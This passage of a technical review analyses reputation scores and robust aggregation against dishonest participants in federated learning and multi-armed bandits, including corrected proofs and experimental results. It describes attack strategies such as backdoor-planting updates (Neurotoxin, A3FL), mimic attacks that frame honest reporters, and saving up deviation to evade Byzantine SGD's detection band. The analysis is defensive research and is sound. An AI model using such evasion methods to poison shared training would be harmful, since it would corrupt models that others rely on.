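4. An estimate attacker's rewards are distorted by at least $\varepsilon$ on average. Its estimate may fall short of that by up to $\varepsilon/4$ through chance, and the consensus may be up to $\varepsilon/4$ away from the truth in the attacker's direction. That still leaves a gap above $\varepsilon/2$.
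5. Summed over $K$ arms, an honest reporter's squared gaps come to less than $K\varepsilon^2/4$ and an estimate attacker's to more.
6. A protocol attacker has honest estimates, so its gaps look like everyone else's. The penalty for its conduct during validation has to push it below the honest reporters.

Step 2 is the least obvious, because false reports can survive the trimming. *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) explains why it still holds. Suppose there are at most $f$ liars, the rule drops the $f$ highest and $f$ lowest reports, and two lies survive. Then at most $f-2$ of the reports dropped at either end are lies, so at least two honest reports were dropped at each end. Each surviving lie is between a dropped honest report above it and another below it, so it equals some weighted average of the two. The trimmed mean is therefore a weighted average of honest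 reports alone, and if every honest report is within $\varepsilon/4$ of the truth, so is the trimmed mean. The argument requires more than $2f$ reports.

For model updates, a more general bound is useful. Dong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning*, consider a class of rules that includes the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Krum. Let $\zeta$ be the distance from the honest average to the honest report furthest from it. For every rule in the class, the consensus is within $C_\alpha\zeta$ of the honest average, where $C_\alpha$ depends on the rule and on the share $\alpha$ of dishonest reporters. An honest gap is then at most $(1+C_\alpha)\zeta$. A false report at distance $S$ from the honest average has a gap of at least $S-C_\alpha\zeta$, so separation is certain if

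$$S>(1+2C_\alpha)\,\zeta$$

For the trimmed mean, Dong and colleagues give $C_\alpha$ as $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}/(1-2\alpha)$, leaving out constant factors. Taken at face value, the formula guarantees that a lie will be exposed if it is at least 3.3 times as far from the honest average as the furthest honest report when 30% of reporters are dishonest, or 11 times as far when 45% are. These are worst-case thresholds, and smaller lies will often be exposed too.

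### What the theorem assumes

The theorem holds under a long list of conditions:

- Every honest reporter faces the same reward distribution for a given arm, and it does not change over time. Honest reporters whose data differ need separate treatment.
- Estimate attackers number fewer than $M/2-1$, where $M$ is the number of all participants, and so do protocol attackers.
- Protocol attackers report honest estimates. Nobody attacks both the estimates and the voting.
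- Every estimate attacker distorts every arm by at least a fixed amount, and the system knows that amount.
- Everyone completes the burn-in. In later work, Xu and Klabjan (2026), in *Open Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit with Applications in Permissionless Blockchain*, let participants arrive and leave at any time.
- Forging another participant's signature succeeds only with negligible probability.

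These limits allow a majority of participants to be dishonest. Ten participants could include three estimate attackers, three protocol attackers and only four honest reporters. With a thousand participants, four honest ones would be enough. This is possible because protocol attackers also send honest estimates, so most estimates are still honest. If the three protocol attackers among ten also lied about their rewards, six of the ten reports would be false.

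The condition on every arm matters because the score adds up the squared gaps across arms. Suppose there are ten arms and an honest reporter has a gap of 0.04 on each, for a total squared gap of 0.016. An attacker who matches the consensus on nine arms and lies by 0.12 on the tenth has a total of 0.0144 and ranks higher. A lie about one arm can be enough for an attacker if it makes a poor arm look like the best. Scoring reporters by their largest gap on any arm would rank this attacker below the honest reporter, because the attacker's largest gap is 0.12 and the honest reporter's is 0.04.

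### Slips in the published proof

Several steps are wrong as printed but have simple corrections.

| Step | In the paper | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of honest estimates | The exponent has the squared number of observations in its denominator, so more data weakens the bound | Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives a failure probability of at most $2/t^2$ in round $t$ for rewards between 0 and 1 |
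| Distance from the consensus to the honest average | Proportional to $\zeta^2$, though the bound in Dong and colleagues is proportional to $\zeta$ | Use $\zeta$, or the fact that the trimmed mean stays within the range of honest reports |
| Number of reports trimmed at each end | All dishonest participants, which for six in ten leaves nothing to average | Estimate attackers only |
| Which consensus | The proof bounds one round's consensus, then applies the bound to the running average | Start the running average after burn-in, so that it contains only accurate values |
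| Honest reporters' gap from the running average | At least half the shift | At most half the shift |

The mistaken squaring of $\zeta$ matters. In the running example $\zeta$ is 0.04, so squaring it makes the consensus look 25 times more accurate than the bound allows. But $\zeta$ and its square both shrink to zero as reporters gather data, so the correction lengthens the burn-in without invalidating the result. The reversed inequality in the last row must be a misprint, since the line before it has the correct sign.

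The penalty for protocol attackers needs a new formula, because neither published version has both properties used in the proof. The main text has a square, $\varepsilon^2(y_{ij}-c_j)^2$, although the printed brackets do not balance. The appendix has an exponential, best read as $\varepsilon^2e^{(y_{ij}-c_j)^2}$. According to the proof, honest validators receive no penalty and a protocol attacker's penalty exceeds $\varepsilon^2$. With the square, honest validators receive no penalty, but an attacker's penalty on an arm exceeds $\varepsilon^2$ only if its false value is more than 1 away from the agreed one, which is impossible if both lie between 0 and 1. With the exponential, an attacker's penalty does exceed $\varepsilon^2$, but an honest validator is penalized exactly $\varepsilon^2$ per arm, because $e^0=1$.

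The difference can rank an attacker above an honest reporter. Suppose there is one arm and $\varepsilon=0.1$. Under the square, an honest reporter with a gap of 0.04 has $U=-0.0016$. A protocol attacker whose estimate matches the consensus exactly, but who signs a value 0.30 away from the agreed one, has $U=-0.0009$ and ranks higher. Under the exponential, the honest reporter scores −0.0116 and the attacker −0.0109, so the attacker still ranks higher.

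A fixed penalty would solve this. Two conflicting signatures prove misconduct whatever the size of the discrepancy, so the system can subtract the same amount from the score of anyone who produces them. The penalty must exceed $K\varepsilon^2/4$, the most that honest reporters can lose through their gaps. The paper's proof compares scores on a single arm, where a penalty of $\varepsilon^2$ would be enough, but with ten arms it might not be. A penalty of $K\varepsilon^2$ works for any number of arms.

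Even then, the result is weaker than the paper's statement that honest participants outrank every malicious one. A protocol attacker gives honest estimates, and until it serves as a validator it has no chance to send conflicting messages, so its score can be as good as anyone's. The proof mentions this case but counts it as harmless, because an attacker outside the group of validators cannot disrupt their vote. This leaves open what happens when a high score gets the attacker into the group, which is a question about how validators are chosen.

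So the theorem holds with repairs. After burn-in, honest reporters outrank both estimate attackers who distort every arm by at least $\varepsilon$ and protocol attackers who have been caught. The result now depends mostly on the minimum-distortion assumption.

### The minimum shift

Xu and Klabjan introduce this assumption because, in one version of their system, honest participants incur a constant penalty whenever a false estimate enters the consensus. Nobody can exclude attackers who stay close enough to the truth, so the penalty recurs in every round. Xu and Klabjan do not need the assumption in another version, where the penalty shrinks as the consensus improves.

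They formulate it with the contamination model of the statistician Peter Huber, in which a small share of the data comes from some other source. If an attacker's rewards come from the honest distribution with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and from another distribution $q$ with probability $\varepsilon$, the average reward it reports is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\mu+\varepsilon\,m_q$$

where $\mu$ is the true average and $m_q$ is the average of $q$. The shift is therefore $\varepsilon(m_q-\mu)$. The proof instead uses $\varepsilon$ times the smallest value that $q$ can produce, which is a different number. Take $\mu=0.50$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, and let $q$ always return 0.50. The proof gives the attacker a shift of at least 0.05, but the true shift is zero. Even if $q$ always returned 1, the shift would be only 0.05, half of $\varepsilon$.

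The paper also gives a relaxed version that implies an average shift of at least $\varepsilon$, but only upwards, so it does not cover an attacker who makes a good arm look bad. The wording is a further problem. The paper defines a "safe zone" of participants whose rewards contain the distortion and then assumes that no estimate attacker is inside it, but the proof works only if all of them are. The simplest repair is to drop the contamination model and assume that each estimate attacker's average differs from the true one by at least $\varepsilon$, in either direction, on every arm.

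Xu and Klabjan describe their assumption as consistent with *Private and Byzantine-Proof Cooperative Decision-Making* (Dubey and Pentland, 2020), which used the same contamination model for a different purpose. In that paper, dishonest agents report the true reward most of the time and, with probability $\varepsilon$, a draw from a fixed unknown distribution. The algorithm pools individual rewards and computes a trimmed average that tolerates this much contamination. It needs no minimum shift because it does not try to identify the liars. Dubey and Pentland treat $\varepsilon$ as an upper limit on corruption and note that overestimating it is safe, whereas for a score that must separate honest from dishonest agents it is a lower limit, and overestimating it lets smaller lies through.

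Dubey and Pentland tested their algorithm with 200 agents, true averages between 0.3 and 0.7, and $\varepsilon=0.001$. If the false draws also lie between 0 and 1, they shift an arm's average by at most 0.0007. By the quarter rule, a reporter would need about 31 million observations of an arm before its own estimate was accurate enough to detect a shift that small.

The assumption also fails against someone who wants to avoid detection. Xu and Klabjan acknowledge that, under the constant cost, a malicious participant does best by sending information accurate enough that honest participants cannot identify it. The three liars at 0.55 do roughly this. If the system sets $\varepsilon=0.1$, their shift of 0.05 violates the assumption. The paper's own filter, which keeps reports within 0.05 of the trimmed mean of 0.5175, then expels the honest reporter at 0.46 and keeps all three liars. The nine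 remaining reports average 0.521, and the liars outrank the honest reporters at 0.46, 0.48 and 0.49 because they are closer to that average.

Lies this small do limited damage, which counts in the score's favour. But estimating an arm worth 0.50 at 0.521 is enough to make that arm look better than one worth 0.51, and reporters who then choose it lose 0.01 on every pull.

Measuring distances between reporters instead of from a consensus still requires attackers' reports to be shifted by some minimum amount. *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction* (2024) scores reporters in conformal prediction, a method that puts a range around each prediction so that the true answer falls inside it a chosen share of the time. Each reporter sends a summary of the model's errors on its data. The server scores each reporter by the average distance from its summary to those of a fixed number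 of nearest neighbours, much as Krum does. The guarantee requires the honest summaries to be independent draws from one bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, and it depends on how far the closest attacker is from the centre of that distribution.

Suppose each of the ten reporters in the running example is scored by its average distance to its six nearest neighbours. If the liars report 0.80, their average distance is 0.188, against 0.047 for the worst honest reporter, so they rank last. If they report 0.55, their average distance is 0.0217, and only the honest reporter at 0.54 does better, with 0.0200. Because the liars send identical reports, each has two neighbours at distance zero, so this score rewards them for agreeing with each other, unlike a score based on the gap from the median.

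### How long the burn-in has to be

A designer cannot make attackers lie more, but can reduce the spread of the honest reports by collecting more data before relying on the scores. If single rewards have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average of $n$ rewards is within $\varepsilon/4$ of the truth 95% of the time when

$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{\varepsilon/4}\right)^2$$

With $\sigma=0.5$, the largest possible value for rewards between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon=0.1$, each reporter needs about 1,540 observations per arm.

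| Smallest lie to expose, $\varepsilon$ | Observations per arm | Rounds with ten arms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 380 | 3,800 |
| 0.1 | 1,540 | 15,400 |
| 0.05 | 6,150 | 61,500 |
| 0.01 | 154,000 | 1.54 million |

Halving the smallest lie that the score should detect quadruples the burn-in. The burn-in of 1,540 observations is for one honest reporter and one arm. With seven honest reporters, it gives only about a 70% chance that all of them are accurate on a given arm, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 2,900 observations.

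The theorem asks for still more, because the ranking has to hold in every later round. After burn-in, reporters mostly pull the arms that look best, so their data on poor arms grow slowly. The burn-in has to supply enough data on those arms for the whole run. Xu and Klabjan say that its length is of order $\log T$, where $T$ is the total number of rounds. The constant in front of the logarithm matters just as much. Using their error margin of $\sqrt{\log t/n}$ and the quarter rule, the burn-in is about

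$$L=\frac{16\,K\log T}{\varepsilon^2}$$

With ten arms, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a million rounds, $L$ is about 221,000, more than a fifth of the run. With 100 million rounds, it is about 295,000, or 0.3% of the run. During these $L$ rounds, reporters pull every arm equally often, including the bad ones, so their regret grows steadily. The scheme therefore suits long runs with few arms and attackers who tell large lies.

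The quarter rule is cautious, and far fewer observations can be enough to separate liars from honest reporters. In the running example, the spread of the honest estimates corresponds to roughly 400 observations each if $\sigma=0.5$, far fewer than 1,540. Liars at 0.60 would still be 0.085 from the median, compared with 0.055 for the worst honest reporter.

Better training can also bring honest reports closer together. Lari, Arablouei and Werner (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing*, again rate reporters by their summaries of the model's errors. A model that attackers have damaged during training makes larger and more varied errors, which spreads out the honest summaries and makes dishonest ones harder to detect. In their method, each reporter sends only $M$ of the model's $D$ parameters, chosen at random, in each round. If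 attackers add random noise to their updates, the expected energy (squared size) of each attacker's noise falls to $M/D$ of what it would otherwise be. Training also progresses more slowly, so the method helps only when the noise it keeps out matters more than the lost speed.

Lari and colleagues show that smaller training errors allow a larger guaranteed margin between honest and dishonest summaries if the attackers' summaries do not change. Their analysis covers a linear model and attackers whose noise does not depend on which parameters the method selects. An attacker who sees the selection could concentrate its noise on those parameters.

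## Honest reporters whose data differ from the rest

A longer burn-in brings honest reports closer together only if the reporters are measuring the same thing. If a drug works better in young patients, a children's hospital and a care home will report different success rates however many patients they treat, because more data only makes each report more accurate about its own patients. The literature calls this difference between reporters' data heterogeneity. A score that treats a large gap from the other reports as a sign of dishonesty will penalise whichever honest reporter has the most unusual data.

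### One minority, two explanations

Suppose seven of ten reporters say 0.50 and the other three say 0.80. If all ten are honest, and the three serve a population in which the true value is 0.80, the right answer for the whole group is the average of all ten reports, 0.59. If the three are lying, the right answer is 0.50. As with the two equal groups earlier, the reports are identical in both cases, so any rule must give the same answer in both. The answer with the smallest worst-case error is 0.545, which is off by 0.045 in either case.

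A reputation score has the same problem. It must give the three reporters the same ratings in both cases, so it will either rate three honest reporters as untrustworthy or rate three liars as trustworthy.

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) turned this argument into a lower bound for model training. Let $\delta$ be the share of dishonest reporters and $\zeta^2$ the average squared distance between an honest reporter's gradient and the average honest gradient. Every algorithm has some training problem on which the finished model's squared gradient, which would be zero at a perfect solution, is at least of order $\delta\zeta^2$. The bound holds regardless of how long training runs or how much data each reporter has.

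The ten-reporter example follows the same steps. If a share $\delta$ of the reports differs from the rest by $D$, the two possible right answers are $\delta D$ apart, so the error is at least $\delta D/2$ in one of the cases. When everyone is honest, the spread of the reports is $\zeta^2=\delta(1-\delta)D^2$. Substituting this for $D$ gives

$$\left(\frac{\delta D}{2}\right)^2=\frac{\delta\zeta^2}{4(1-\delta)}\;\ge\;\frac{\delta\zeta^2}{4}$$

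With $\delta=0.3$ and $D=0.3$, $\zeta^2$ is 0.0189 and the left side is $0.045^2$. The unavoidable squared error grows in proportion to both the attackers' share and the spread among honest reporters. An honest majority limits this error, but it disappears only if the attackers' share or the spread is zero.

Karimireddy and his co-authors also showed that the bound can be avoided if a model has enough parameters to fit every honest reporter's data at once. All the honest gradients then shrink towards zero as training nears the solution, so honest reporters agree more and more and a false update stands out. The proof assumes that the spread among honest gradients is at most $B^2$ times the squared overall gradient, and it requires $B^2<1/(60c\delta)$, where $c$ is the constant in the robust rule's error bound. For the geometric median their $c$ is at least 16, so with a fifth of reporters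 dishonest, $B^2$ would have to be below 1/192. They consider this condition mild because $B^2$ can always be lowered by also allowing a fixed spread $\zeta^2$, but that brings back the error of order $\delta\zeta^2$. The result doesn't help a coordinator estimating a single quantity, because one number can't equal both 0.50 and 0.80.

### What honest minorities lose when nobody attacks

If almost equal numbers of honest reporters hold +1 and −1, the average is close to 0, but the median, the geometric median and Krum all return +1 or −1. Karimireddy and colleagues saw the same effect in training. They sorted images of handwritten digits by digit before dividing them among the workers, and made the most common digit 500 times as frequent as the rarest. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9%, the geometric median 82.6% and the median 80.4%. The test images had the same imbalance,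 so the models trained with the three robust rules could have reached these figures by learning only the two or three most common digits, and nothing from the workers who held the rare ones.

Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, looked for this effect in real medical data from four hospitals treating heart disease, six regions with breast cancer records and six centres with images of skin lesions. The median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median all gave the least influence to whichever institution sent the most atypical updates. In the heart data, this was the smallest hospital, a Swiss one with 6% of the training records. In the other two collections, the larger institutions tended to lose influence. A score based on gaps could therefore penalise a large contributor as easily as a small one.

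Weighting reports by the number of patients doesn't solve the problem. One skin centre holds 53.4% of the training images, so a weighted median returns that centre's update whatever the others send, even if that centre is the attacker.

Malkani also measured something close to the effect of wrongly excluding a hospital. He paired each attacked run with a control run in which the attacking hospital was absent. When the largest hospital was the attacker, its absence alone lowered the performance of rules that count every hospital equally by 15.0 to 19.1 percentage points on the heart data and 7.5 to 10.4 on the skin data. The false updates themselves accounted for less than 4 points. A score that mistakenly expelled an honest hospital of that size would cause the loss from absence without preventing any loss from false updates.

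### Averaging reports before filtering them

Two remedies reduce the spread of honest reports, the source of the trouble, before the robust rule runs. Bucketing, proposed by Karimireddy and colleagues, divides the reports at random into groups of $s$, averages each group and passes the averages to the robust rule. Among groups with no dishonest reporters, the variance of the averages is lower by a factor of $s$. The server draws new groups every round, so unusual data have a fair chance of being counted over time. With groups of two, accuracy on the lopsided digits rose from 80% to 96% for the median and from 83% to 97% for the geometric median.

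The drawback of bucketing is that one liar contaminates a whole group. If the running example's ten reporters form five pairs, the three liars have a two-in-three chance of landing in different pairs. Three of the five averages then contain a lie, and the median is one of them. With the liars at 0.80, the median is at least 0.63, compared with 0.515 without bucketing, and liars who sent larger numbers could push it as far as they liked. The theorem avoids this by limiting group size, but when 30% of reporters are dishonest the limit is one, so nothing is averaged. Having few reporters can also rule out bucketing. Malkani points out that it needs more than $2f$ groups to withstand $f$ attackers, which is impossible with four hospitals.

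Bucketing has a further drawback for reputation scores, because the robust rule accepts or rejects whole groups and honest members share the blame. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) describes a score that works on groups. Every reporter starts at 1, and whenever the model's error jumps, everybody who took part in that round loses a fixed share of their reputation. Good rounds restore it gradually. Honest reporters who share a round with an attacker therefore lose reputation for a while, and during that time their scores are a poor measure of their own conduct.

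Allouah and colleagues proposed nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each report with the average of the $n-f$ reports closest to it, itself included, and then applies a robust rule. In the running example with the liars at 0.80, each honest reporter's seven nearest reports are the seven honest ones, so every honest report becomes exactly 0.50. Each liar's seven nearest include four honest reports, so the liars move to 0.64 and still stand out.

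Both methods were tested on handwritten digits with 17 workers, four of them dishonest, and very uneven data. The table gives the lowest accuracy, in percent, across five attacks. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98%. The figures are the best accuracy at any point in training, so the finished models may have been less accurate.

| Robust rule | Alone | After bucketing | After mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
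| Krum | 10 | 36 | 70 |
| Geometric median | 58 | 40 | 75 |
| Median | 19 | 43 | 75 |
| Trimmed mean | 27 | 43 | 79 |

Mixing gave the best worst-case results for all four rules, while bucketing made the geometric median worse. Mixing is now a standard option, and *ByzFL* (2025), a software library for robust federated learning, shows users how to apply it before Multi-Krum.

The theory is less impressive for small groups. If a rule has robustness coefficient $\kappa$, Allouah and colleagues prove that adding the mixing step gives a coefficient of at most

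$$\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1)$$

The fraction is below 1 only if fewer than one reporter in nine is dishonest. With three dishonest reporters among ten, it is 3.4, so the guarantee is weaker after mixing than before, and the argument for mixing depends on experiments like the one above. The server also needs a value for $f$, and the computation needed to find neighbours grows with the square of the number of reporters.

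Mixing can also erase the difference a score depends on. Suppose five honest reporters report 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, two honest reporters with unusual data report 0.70, and three liars report 0.80. The median is 0.61. The honest reporters are 0.09 to 0.13 away from it and the liars are 0.19 away, so a score based on this gap would rank every honest reporter above every liar. After mixing, the first five values all become 0.557. The two unusual reporters and the three liars have the same nearest neighbours, so their values all become 0.69. The median is now halfway between 0.557 and 0.69, so all ten reporters have the same gap.

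### A score built from a filter's decisions

Bouchiha and Blanc tested the combination of mixing and reputation most thoroughly. Their system, R2CFL, uses no test data to judge a worker. In each round, worker $i$ earns

$$C_i=\alpha\,\hat C_i+(1-\alpha)\,\text{Reliable}_i$$

where $\text{Reliable}_i$ is 1 if the filter accepted the worker's update and 0 otherwise. $\hat C_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher the closer the update is to the others, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. The reputation is a moving average of these values.

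The experiments used 20 workers, six of them malicious, and three image datasets: FashionMNIST (clothing), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). The researchers divided each dataset among the workers either evenly or unevenly. One attack, OMP, ran throughout training and was meant to ruin the model. The other two, Neurotoxin and A3FL, planted backdoors and ran only from round 60 to 80.

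The compared filters judge updates in different ways. FLAME and DeepSight group similar updates and discard suspicious groups. SSMTD compares each update's direction with a reference model and filters by the median. AutoDFL measures how much each update improves the model's accuracy and loss, and keeps the best 13. The other three are Multi-Krum alone, Multi-Krum after ordinary mixing, and R2CFL's filter, which mixes updates using reputation weights.

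The table gives their results for A3FL on CIFAR-10. All columns except the last are for uneven data. The difference is the average reputation of honest reporters minus that of malicious ones.

| Filter | True positive rate | False positive rate | Honest reputation | Malicious reputation | Difference | Difference, even data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2CFL | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
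| Mixing, Multi-Krum | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| FLAME | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| SSMTD | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| AutoDFL | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| DeepSight | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Under the backdoor attacks, the best filters caught about 97% of malicious workers on all three image sets but wrongly flagged about a quarter of the honest ones. Only AutoDFL suffered much from uneven data. A backdoored update hardly changes ordinary accuracy, so it passes AutoDFL's test, while an honest worker with uneven data may look unhelpful. On the clothing images, the difference between the share of malicious workers AutoDFL caught and the share of honest workers it flagged fell from 0.67 with even data to 0.35 with uneven data. On the traffic signs,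 the difference was only 0.36 with even data, so uneven data is not AutoDFL's only weakness.

The reputations in the table come from a simulation. Bouchiha and Blanc took each filter's error rates and drew accept-or-reject decisions at random, with an honest worker rejected at the false positive rate and a malicious one at the true positive rate. A straight line reproduces all 42 differences they report to within 0.03:

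$$\text{difference}\approx 0.21+0.7\,(\text{true positive rate}-\text{false positive rate})$$

The paper presents the match between scores and error rates as evidence that the reputation model is faithful, but the simulation makes that match inevitable. The score depends on the filter's quality and adds no independent evidence. The constant difference of 0.21 is odder. DeepSight flagged nobody and still produced it, so it must come from $\hat C_i$, the part of the score based on distance. The simulation evidently assumes that malicious updates measure as more distant even when the filter cannot find them.

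The simulation also gives every honest worker the same chance of rejection in each round, an assumption that fails when workers' data differ. AutoDFL's false positive rate of 0.28 could mean that each of the 14 honest workers fails about a quarter of the time, or that the same four fail every time. The averages in the table would be the same in both cases. By the fitted line, a worker whom the filter always rejects ends up with a reputation of about 0.27, below the average attacker's 0.39 under AutoDFL. Showing that the score treats unusual honest workers fairly would require each worker's record from the real training runs.

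The text and tables disagree in several places. Multi-Krum's difference is about 0.68 in the text and 0.70 to 0.73 in the table. Under AutoDFL, malicious workers reach reputations of up to 0.85 in the text but at most 0.42 in the table. FLAME's false positive rate is at most 0.38 in the text and 0.41 in the table. The final simulated round is 50 in the text and 100 in the table. None of these discrepancies changes the ranking of the filters.

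The false positive rates under the OMP attack are a bigger problem. A filter that keeps 13 of 20 workers flags seven, and only six are malicious, so it must flag at least one of the 14 honest workers in every round. That is a false positive rate of at least 0.071, yet R2CFL's reported rates under this attack are between 0.001 and 0.004. For SSMTD, the same calculation matches the reported rates of 0.286 to 0.289. If its median rule drops ten workers, including all six attackers, it must also drop four honest ones, a rate of 0.286.

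One possible explanation is that the mixing methods count a worker as accepted when its update enters any of the 13 selected mixtures. This would fit another result in the same paper, where mixing with 12 neighbours instead of three cut the false positive rate from 0.28 to 0.12. But plain Multi-Krum, which does no mixing, also has a reported rate of 0.003 on the traffic signs with uneven data, and AutoDFL reports rates as low as 0.001. Either these filters did not always keep 13 workers or the rates measure something else.

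The quota probably explains much of the 0.25 as well, since Multi-Krum's rate is 0.35 whenever nobody is attacking. If the rate is 0.35 before an attack and 0.071 after it begins, the average over 100 rounds is 0.24 for an attack starting in round 60 and 0.16 for one starting in round 30. Bouchiha and Blanc report 0.26 and 0.18, and 0.07 when the attack runs from the beginning. A filter with a fixed quota would produce nearly the same figures without attackers blending in over time, which is how they explain the rise.

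### Framing an honest reporter

Attackers can exploit differences among honest reporters' data by sending reports that look plausible. Suppose seven honest reporters with different populations report 0.40, 0.44, 0.48, 0.50, 0.52, 0.56 and 0.60, and the coordinator removes anyone whose gap from the median exceeds 0.11. Without liars, the median is 0.50 and everybody stays. Now three liars join and copy the highest honest report, 0.60. The median rises to 0.54, and the coordinator removes the honest reporter at 0.40, whose gap is now 0.14. In the next round the median is 0.56, and the coordinator removes the reporter at 0.44. The median then settles at 0.58, with two honest reporters removed and all three liars remaining.

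Karimireddy and colleagues call this copying a mimic attack and tested it with 25 workers, five of them dishonest. The attackers watch the honest updates for a while, find the direction in which they vary most and copy a worker whose updates are far out along it. When all workers had similar data, every method reached 90% to 93% accuracy. When each worker held different digits, accuracy fell to 64% with the median and 37% with Krum, but stayed at 93% with plain averaging. Bucketing in groups of two raised the median to 79% and Krum to 53%. The attack mainly harmed the robust rules, which gave too much weight to the copied worker and too little to the others.

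This experiment measured the model's accuracy, not the reputation of the neglected workers. Another of their tests is more relevant to reputation because it recorded whose update Krum selected in each round. The data were uneven, and the attackers had trained on wrong labels. Krum selected the attackers' updates almost every time, so a reputation score based on its selections would have ranked them first. Larger buckets spread the selections more evenly.

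## Keeping a record over many rounds

In the running example, liars who report 0.55 outrank some of the honest reporters, and no formula that uses a single round can prevent it. If all ten report many times and the honest ones use fresh data each time, an honest reporter is as likely to be too high as too low in each round, so its errors partly cancel. A liar's errors all point the same way. The honest estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.025, so after $t$ rounds an honest reporter's errors add up to roughly $0.025\sqrt{t}$, while a liar's add up to $0.05\,t$. After 100 rounds, these totals are about 0.25 for an honest reporter and 5 for a liar.

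Some attacks can't be detected without a record of past rounds. Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, explain that attackers can shift the result in every round by an amount that looks like the noise in honest reports, which is enough to stop training from reaching the solution. Honest reporters could reduce their noise by using more data per round, but over $T$ rounds each would need on the order of $T$ examples per round, or $T^2$ in all.

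A record does not help honest reporters whose data differ from the rest, because they deviate consistently, as dishonest reporters do. Most of the methods in this section that have proofs therefore assume that all honest reporters draw on the same source of data.

### Byzantine SGD

Alistarh and colleagues turned the idea into a rule for removing machines. In each round, every one of $m$ machines sends a gradient computed from one random example. An honest gradient is right on average and never off by more than $V$. After $T$ rounds, an honest machine's average report $B_i$ is, with high probability, close to the average true gradient $B_\star$:

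$$\lVert B_i-B_\star\rVert \lesssim \frac{V}{\sqrt{T}}$$

A machine outside this band is almost certainly dishonest, and the server removes it permanently. The server does not know $B_\star$, so it chooses a reference from the machines' records, as SafeguardSGD does.

In the actual algorithm, the server compares totals and allows a distance of $4V\sqrt{T\log(16mT/\delta)}$, where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure. With ten machines, 10,000 rounds and $\delta=0.05$, this is about $1{,}660V$, or an average of $0.17V$ per round. With this threshold, the server keeps every honest machine with high probability.

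An attacker could still push the model one way when it is on one side of its starting point and the opposite way when it is on the other side. These pushes do damage even though they cancel in the average. To detect them, the server keeps another total for each machine, adding up each reported gradient multiplied by the model's displacement from its starting point.

The guarantee covers convex problems with a share $\alpha$ of dishonest machines below one half. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error falls below $\varepsilon$ after

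$$T \approx \frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 m}+\frac{\alpha^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

rounds. Ordinary training without attackers needs the first two terms. The third is the cost of attackers who stay inside the band. Each of the $\alpha m$ attackers can build up a total deviation of order $\sqrt{T}$, and spreading that over $m$ machines and $T$ rounds leaves an error of order $\alpha/\sqrt{T}$. To get it below $\varepsilon$, training has to run for about $\alpha^2/\varepsilon^2$ rounds.

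With $\alpha=0.3$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the attackers add 900 rounds however many machines take part. The $1/(\varepsilon^2m)$ term falls from 1,000 rounds with ten machines to 10 with a thousand. Extra machines therefore stop helping much beyond about $1/\alpha^2$, which is 11 here.

No better way of keeping the record could avoid the extra rounds that dishonest machines make necessary. Alistarh and colleagues consider two problems in which the error is a straight line, sloping gently up in one and down in the other. An algorithm that solves both has to tell them apart. After $T$ rounds, an honest machine's data differ between the two problems by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon\sqrt{T}$, and a share $\alpha$ of dishonest machines can hide any difference up to order $\alpha$. The algorithm therefore needs at least on the order of $\alpha^2/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, which matches the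 guarantee up to logarithmic factors.

### Saving up deviation and spending it at once

The band limits a machine's total deviation but not when it deviates. Over 10,000 rounds, again leaving out constants, it allows a total deviation of $100V$. A machine can deviate by $0.01V$ in every round, or by $V$ in 100 consecutive rounds and not at all in the others.

The same three researchers, with Faeze Ebrahimian, demonstrated the problem two years later. They trained ResNet-20, a neural network that classifies images, on the CIFAR-10 photographs with ten workers, four of them dishonest. They first measured how much total deviation an honest worker can build up in a normal run. The attackers then behaved honestly except for five consecutive epochs (passes through the training data), when they multiplied their gradients by −5. The average of the ten gradients in those epochs is $(6-4\times5)/10=-1.4$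 times the true one, so each step makes the model worse.

The algorithm caught none of the attackers during the five epochs. When the attack began in the first half of training, the network's parameters grew without limit within one epoch. When it began after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of each training step), accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing, within one epoch. When the attack began after the second cut, accuracy fell to 11% within two epochs and never got back above 40%.

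This does not contradict the 2018 proof, which covers only convex problems in which the model is kept within a fixed distance of its starting point. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the rule cannot be trusted for the training most people want to protect.

### Two time windows

SafeguardSGD, the fix proposed in the same paper, resets the totals at regular intervals. The server keeps two totals for each worker, one over a short window of $T_0$ rounds and one over a longer window of $T_1$ rounds, and removes any worker whose total strays too far in either. The threshold for removal in each window grows with the square root of the window's length. Because the totals reset, an attacker can no longer deviate less in one window in order to deviate more in the next.

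Short windows limit sudden bursts but let slow pushing add up. Over 10,000 rounds, windows of 100 rounds allow a deviation of only $10V$ at a time but $1{,}000V$ over the run. A single window covering the whole run reduces the total to $100V$, but a dishonest reporter can use all of it at once.

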